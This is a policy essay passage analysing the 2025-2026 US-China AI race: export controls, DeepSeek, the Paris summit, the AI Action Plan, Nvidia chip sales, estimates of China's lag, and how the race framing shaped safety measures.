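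Some in Washington concluded that export controls had failed, or even backfired. Axios' *AI+* (2025) had suggested ten days before the crash that the controls might have preserved a short American lead while pushing Chinese companies to do more with less. Others thought the controls needed tightening. Randall Schriver, vice chair of the commission that wanted a Manhattan Project, told Axios that the timing of DeepSeek's news was "really quite helpful" as the administration considered stricter controls. Amodei also wanted them tightened. In this view, the number of chips still mattered because American companies could copy DeepSeek's methods and apply them to many more chips.

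The second reading is stronger, though it doesn't make the controls a success. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which the 2022 limits allowed until Washington tightened them in October 2023, so V3 tested only rules that had a large gap. DeepSeek's chief executive had also said that money was never the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Still, V3 refutes the hope that controls could keep China from building near-frontier models at all.

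### The Paris summit

Two weeks after the crash, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. France, which hosted with India, changed the name from Britain's AI Safety Summit to the AI Action Summit and focused mostly on investment, jobs, energy use and public access to AI. Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of planned private investment in French AI.

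Vice President JD Vance told the audience on February 11 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Two years earlier he had been inclined to agree with Musk's call for caution, but now he said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned that large companies asking for safety rules may want protection from smaller competitors, which is a fair suspicion but has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

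Vance then turned to authoritarian regimes, clearly meaning China, though he did not name it. He accused some of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. He said that governments that bought cheap, subsidized technology from such regimes were chaining themselves to a master that would seize their information infrastructure. Vance used China mainly as a reason to buy American technology and said little about who would reach AGI first.

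About 60 countries signed the closing statement, including China, France, India, Japan and Canada. They called for open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable AI, and warned against market concentration. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American delegation published no detailed reason, but Vance made its dislike of international rules fairly obvious in his speech.

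At Bletchley, some British politicians had worried that China would sign and then ignore its promises. In Paris, China signed the summit statement, but the United States and Britain, which had done the most to set up government testing of AI, did not. This contrast has limited significance, since the statement bound no one and China gave up nothing by signing. For people worried about AI itself, the summit's agenda was a bigger setback than the missing signatures. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to deal with security risks and the speed of progress.

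Both testing institutes soon dropped "safety" from their names. On February 14 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or free speech. Its research on loss of control continued. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI remained responsible for voluntary testing of models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and also became responsible for assessing foreign AI for hidden vulnerabilities and malign influence.

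### The AI Action Plan

On July 23, 2025, the White House published the plan Trump had ordered, under the title *Winning the Race*. Its opening sentence says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai that week said this line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

The plan lists more than 90 actions under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Federal agencies were to remove rules that hold AI back and to consider steering money away from states with burdensome AI laws. They were to speed up permits for data centers and power supply, buy more AI for the government, especially the military, and encourage open-weight models. They were also to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications to allied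 countries.

The plan kept safety work, mostly as a matter of national security. CAISI would evaluate frontier models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also examine Chinese models. Laboratories with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, which should make it harder to build a dangerous pathogen with AI's help. The White House also called for research on how models reach their outputs, known as interpretability, and on ways to control AI systems, conceding that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output.

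This is more than Vance's speech suggested, and more than the National Security Commission on AI offered on catastrophic misuse in 2021. But the White House justified the interpretability research largely by the needs of defense, where an unpredictable system could get people killed, and it did not discuss the broader risk of people losing control of AI. It also did not require any developer to test a model or delay its release.

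### Two meanings of winning

By 2025 American officials agreed that the United States had to win the race, but they defined winning differently. Many of Biden's advisers, like Aschenbrenner, thought it meant reaching AGI before China. The Biden administration relied mainly on denying China chips. Aschenbrenner welcomed those controls but thought it most urgent to stop China from stealing the labs' methods and models. For Sacks, winning meant that "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack," as he put it in June (quoted in a later edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). A tech stack is everything needed to run AI, from chips to applications.

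| | Reaching AGI first | Spreading American technology |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure of success | Months of lead over China | Share of the world's AI running on American products |
| Effect of selling chips to China | Shortens the lead | Keeps Chinese developers dependent |
| Main danger | China gains a decisive advantage | Huawei and other Chinese suppliers win the market |
| Place for safety work | The leader can spend part of its lead on it | No obvious moment to slow down |

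Which meaning makes sense depends largely on how soon AGI will arrive. If it is a few years away, the best chips are the scarcest thing a country needs to gain enormous power, and selling them to a rival is foolish. If it is distant or will never come, blocking a sale mostly gives Huawei a customer. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, took the latter view and called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong."

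The commercial idea did not begin with Trump. Sullivan told Axios in January that Andreessen had urged him to think about getting other countries to run AI "on American rails," and that he considered this a very fair point. The AI Action Plan calls for exporting American AI to allies and for enforcing chip controls against China more strictly. These two goals are compatible except on the question of whether to sell to China.

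Nvidia asked. After the 2023 rules it had designed a weaker chip for China, the H20, which was poor at training large models but good at running them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" that had only encouraged China to build its own industry, according to Axios. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying so. Over the next year the Trump administration changed course several times:

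| Date in 2025 | Decision on chip sales |
|---|---|
| April | The administration requires a license to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stops sales. |
| May | The Commerce Department announces that it will scrap Biden's worldwide licensing rule, and Trump promotes large chip deals in the Persian Gulf. |
| July | The administration tells Nvidia that it will license the H20 after all. |
| August | Nvidia agrees to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. |
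| December | Trump says he will allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the government. |

In April, officials treated the H20 as something China could use against the United States. By July, Lutnick was defending its sale, arguing that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology. He reassured critics that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. That argument did not apply to the H200, which has roughly six times the H20's raw processing power and is well suited to training. Trump withheld only Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, and its successors.

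Neither theory of winning fully explains the reversals. Lutnick also linked the July decision to a trade deal over rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed from China. The government's 15 percent share of the revenue also gave it a financial interest in sales that it had called a security risk in April. Allowing the sales on those terms was consistent with that warning only if the risk was modest to begin with.

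For anyone who accepted Aschenbrenner's argument, the H200 decision was a serious setback because it threatened to shorten the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work. For Sacks, the sale made sense if it kept Chinese companies from switching to Huawei. But after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Beijing evidently saw dependence on American technology as a danger, which made it hard for Washington to gain an advantage by selling chips.

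## Did the evidence support putting the race first?

Putting the race first made sense only if China was close enough to win it. Chinese models were close by 2025, but estimates of the gap range from about 2 percent in performance to a lag of most of a year, and both can be accurate for the same models.

### How close was China?

Some estimates of the American lead compare scores. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index used Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the Index's figures as evidence that no lead in AI lasts. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), which reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) also give percentages. Other estimates count the months since American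 models reached the level that Chinese models have now. Epoch AI, a research organization, does this with an index that combines many tests, and so does CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center.

| Date | Source | Comparison | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Stanford, cited by Abiri | Users' votes on the top models | 9.3% |
| February 2025 | Stanford, cited by Abiri | Users' votes on the top models | 1.7% |
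| September 2025 | CAISI | DeepSeek's best model and the best of four American ones | Over 20% more software and cyber tasks solved |
| April 2026 | CAISI (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier American models | About 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | Overall performance | 6% |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Overall performance of the top models | About 3% |
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | Combined index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

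The percentages shrink partly because many tests have become too easy. In CAISI's 2026 results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a set of contest mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, a gap of 3 points. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78, a gap of 34 points.

To turn scores into a lag in months, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams. It estimated the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, then looked at when American models had reached each level of ability. V4 was roughly level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek had reported, V4 looked as good as American models only two months old.

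CAISI isn't neutral. Lutnick used its 2025 report to announce that "American AI dominates." But for V4, CAISI committed to its tests in advance and kept some of them private, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average. Any figure for the gap in months is still rough. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that labs release models weeks or months apart, so a lagging model rarely matches an earlier leader exactly.

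The hawks were right that China was close behind the United States, but wrong when they said it had caught up. Eric Schmidt's 2017 prediction that China would be "better than us" by 2025 did not come true, since Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. If Chinese labs had kept up their speed, the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would have used up a four-month American lead and most of a seven-month one.

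Whether Chinese developers could have sustained their progress depends partly on distillation, in which a lab sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

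There is some evidence for the American view. Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed American models by a wide margin when British and American government institutes tested its ability to attack computer systems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation, which would make sense if American models refuse to write many attacks, because an imitator would then have little to copy. But *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) credits efficient model designs, better software and chips that complied with the export rules for the rise of China's open AI.

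None of this shows how much each factor contributed. If distillation explains most of China's catch-up, guarding the outputs of American models would protect the American lead better than skipping safety tests.

### Was China racing to AGI?

China could be close behind without aiming at AGI. Its AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the most comprehensive statement of its national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It mainly aims to get AI into ordinary industries, to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The five-year plan of March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence," but that commits the government to very little. Beijing also hasn't moved to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state AGI program would need.

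CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes Chinese policy as consistent since the 2017 plan, with the focus now broadening from developing AI to spreading it through the economy.

In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, and China published its own action plan for global AI governance. A government that expected to gain a decisive advantage would have little reason to invite other countries to cooperate. But China gave up almost nothing by making these proposals, and they suited its interest in access to foreign chips.

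The best evidence on the other side is that the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Their funding doesn't match that ambition. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese leaders also talk about AI as a contest. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to seize the high ground in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology. A secret AGI program would not appear in a published plan, and Abiri warns that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from statements like Xi's because its internal deliberations are opaque.

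*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." That could change, because an American plan for global dominance gives Beijing a reason to start. But when the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project, it assumed that China's government was already racing to AGI. There is very little evidence of that, though there is plenty of evidence that China was competing in AI.

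In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel makes a case for racing that doesn't depend on China wanting AGI. Drexel argues that China's weak safety culture probably matters more for catastrophic risk than either diplomatic agreements or industry forums. Countries that adopt Chinese AI may also adopt China's safety habits. Drexel expects little from negotiations with Beijing and concludes that the United States should extend its lead as far as it can and spread its own AI abroad.

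Some evidence supports the premise. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without refusing. But NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaking better than other Chinese open-weight models.

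Drexel's remedy is weaker than the premise. A longer American lead doesn't make a Chinese lab more careful, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls cannot stop the lab from publishing a model it has already trained. Drexel replies that the race is under way and that there is no better feasible alternative. Even so, Drexel's argument favors offering the world a safer product, which is hard to reconcile with cutting safety work to go faster.

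### Would safety rules have cost the lead?

Abiri calls the case for deregulation the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it needs three assumptions:

1. A burst of speed produces a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
2. Safety rules slow companies down enough to matter.
3. The security gained by arriving first outweighs the dangers of rushing.

Abiri notes that the gap in scores between American and Chinese models collapsed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and, in 2024, $109 billion in private AI investment to China's $9.3 billion. Rivals can catch up because training gets cheaper, labs publish their methods and researchers change jobs. This is good evidence that nobody can lock in a lead. Still, Epoch AI's figures show that a short American lead has lasted for years. Chinese labs match each American model within months, but by then American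 labs have released a better one.

Abiri is least convincing on the second assumption. He points out that a British program for testing new financial products under supervision cut the time to authorization by 40 percent, and that the median review time for a new drug in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both cases compare good regulation with slower regulation, so they don't show that regulation doesn't slow companies down. In his own account of China, regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months, nearly as long as the average American lead, though most leading Chinese models later got through in weeks, once the paperwork was standard.

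So some rules would slow companies much more than others. Biden's reporting order could not have delayed them by anything like six months. China had had binding rules for generative AI, including security assessments, since August 2023, but Sacks complained that Biden had imposed the order without asking whether China would do the same, and added "Obviously not." A lab can also keep training its next model while a finished one is reviewed before release, so a month's delay in selling a product sets it back less than losing a month of research.

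On the third assumption, Abiri argues that a leader who races without safeguards gives its adversaries the same dangerous capabilities a few months later. He accepts that sacrificing safeguards might be rational if a year of superiority were decisive.

A lead of a few months could be decisive if progress becomes fast enough. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of AI experts saw at least an even chance that technology would be advancing more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At ten times the present pace, a seven-month lead would be worth nearly six years of today's progress. That might be enough to find a rival's missile submarines or build a defense that its missiles could not penetrate.

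Not everyone believes that a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralize nuclear weapons, and others expect spies to erase any advantage. New inventions also have to go through procurement and production. The Trump administration has not acted as if a short lead were decisive either. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny sales of H200-class chips to China and began reviewing them case by case, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*.

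Fast progress would also leave less time to discover that a system is out of control, so Rendall and colleagues count loss of control, along with defeat and war, among the dangers of racing. A short lead may well be valuable, but using none of it to work on safety makes sense only if you think control will be easy.

### Who gained from the race framing?

In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China since 2017. Liu's companion article in Transformer compares what executives said in advertisements, hearings and lobbying documents with the contracts and policies their companies wanted. The idea of a race appears in arguments for military spending, export controls and lighter regulation.

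In an early case, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would "fall behind Chinese competitors."

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make companies test powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The AI Now Institute observes that within fifteen months Sam Altman went from telling senators that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, but his main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost, so the veto is poor evidence that the China argument worked.

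OpenAI's March 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, in every policy proposal. One proposal was to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. OpenAI was facing lawsuits over its training data and would have wanted that change even without competition from China.

Some opponents of regulation cited China as a warning against having too many rules, which is the opposite of portraying it as a rival without rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia, cautioning senators against adopting China's regulations.

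The critics have ties of their own. Hashim edits Transformer, whose funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), focuses on global catastrophic risks and also funds the center where Liu is a resident journalist. Ó hÉigeartaigh has argued against race rhetoric since 2017. Open Philanthropy has also supported RAND and once gave OpenAI $30 million, so its money has not all gone to one side of this debate.

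Self-interest helps explain why a company repeats an argument, but whether the argument is right depends on the evidence about China. Companies with opposite interests also appealed to the race. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls, and Nvidia asked for looser ones. Lobbyists choose arguments that officials already believe. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." China's ambitions and progress were real, so commercial interest probably explains how widely people used the framing better than it explains where the framing came from.

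The public was less eager to trade safety for speed. In 2025 Gallup surveyed Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Schmidt founded. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules. Gallup's question did not cover whether people would accept losing the lead to China, which is what supporters of racing worry about.

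### Rivalry and safety measures in 2026

In May 2026 the White House postponed an executive order on AI and gave competition with China as a reason, an objection that had defeated safety measures before. In June, however, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. Even if every developer waited the full month, the delay would be small compared with the US lead of seven or eight months.

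The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, the main American tool in the race with China, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Rivalry with China did not stop the administration from restricting American companies. It is harder to judge how much this improved safety, because as of early November officials were refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

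Washington and Beijing also started talking again. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. These arrangements don't limit what either country may build.

In November Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.
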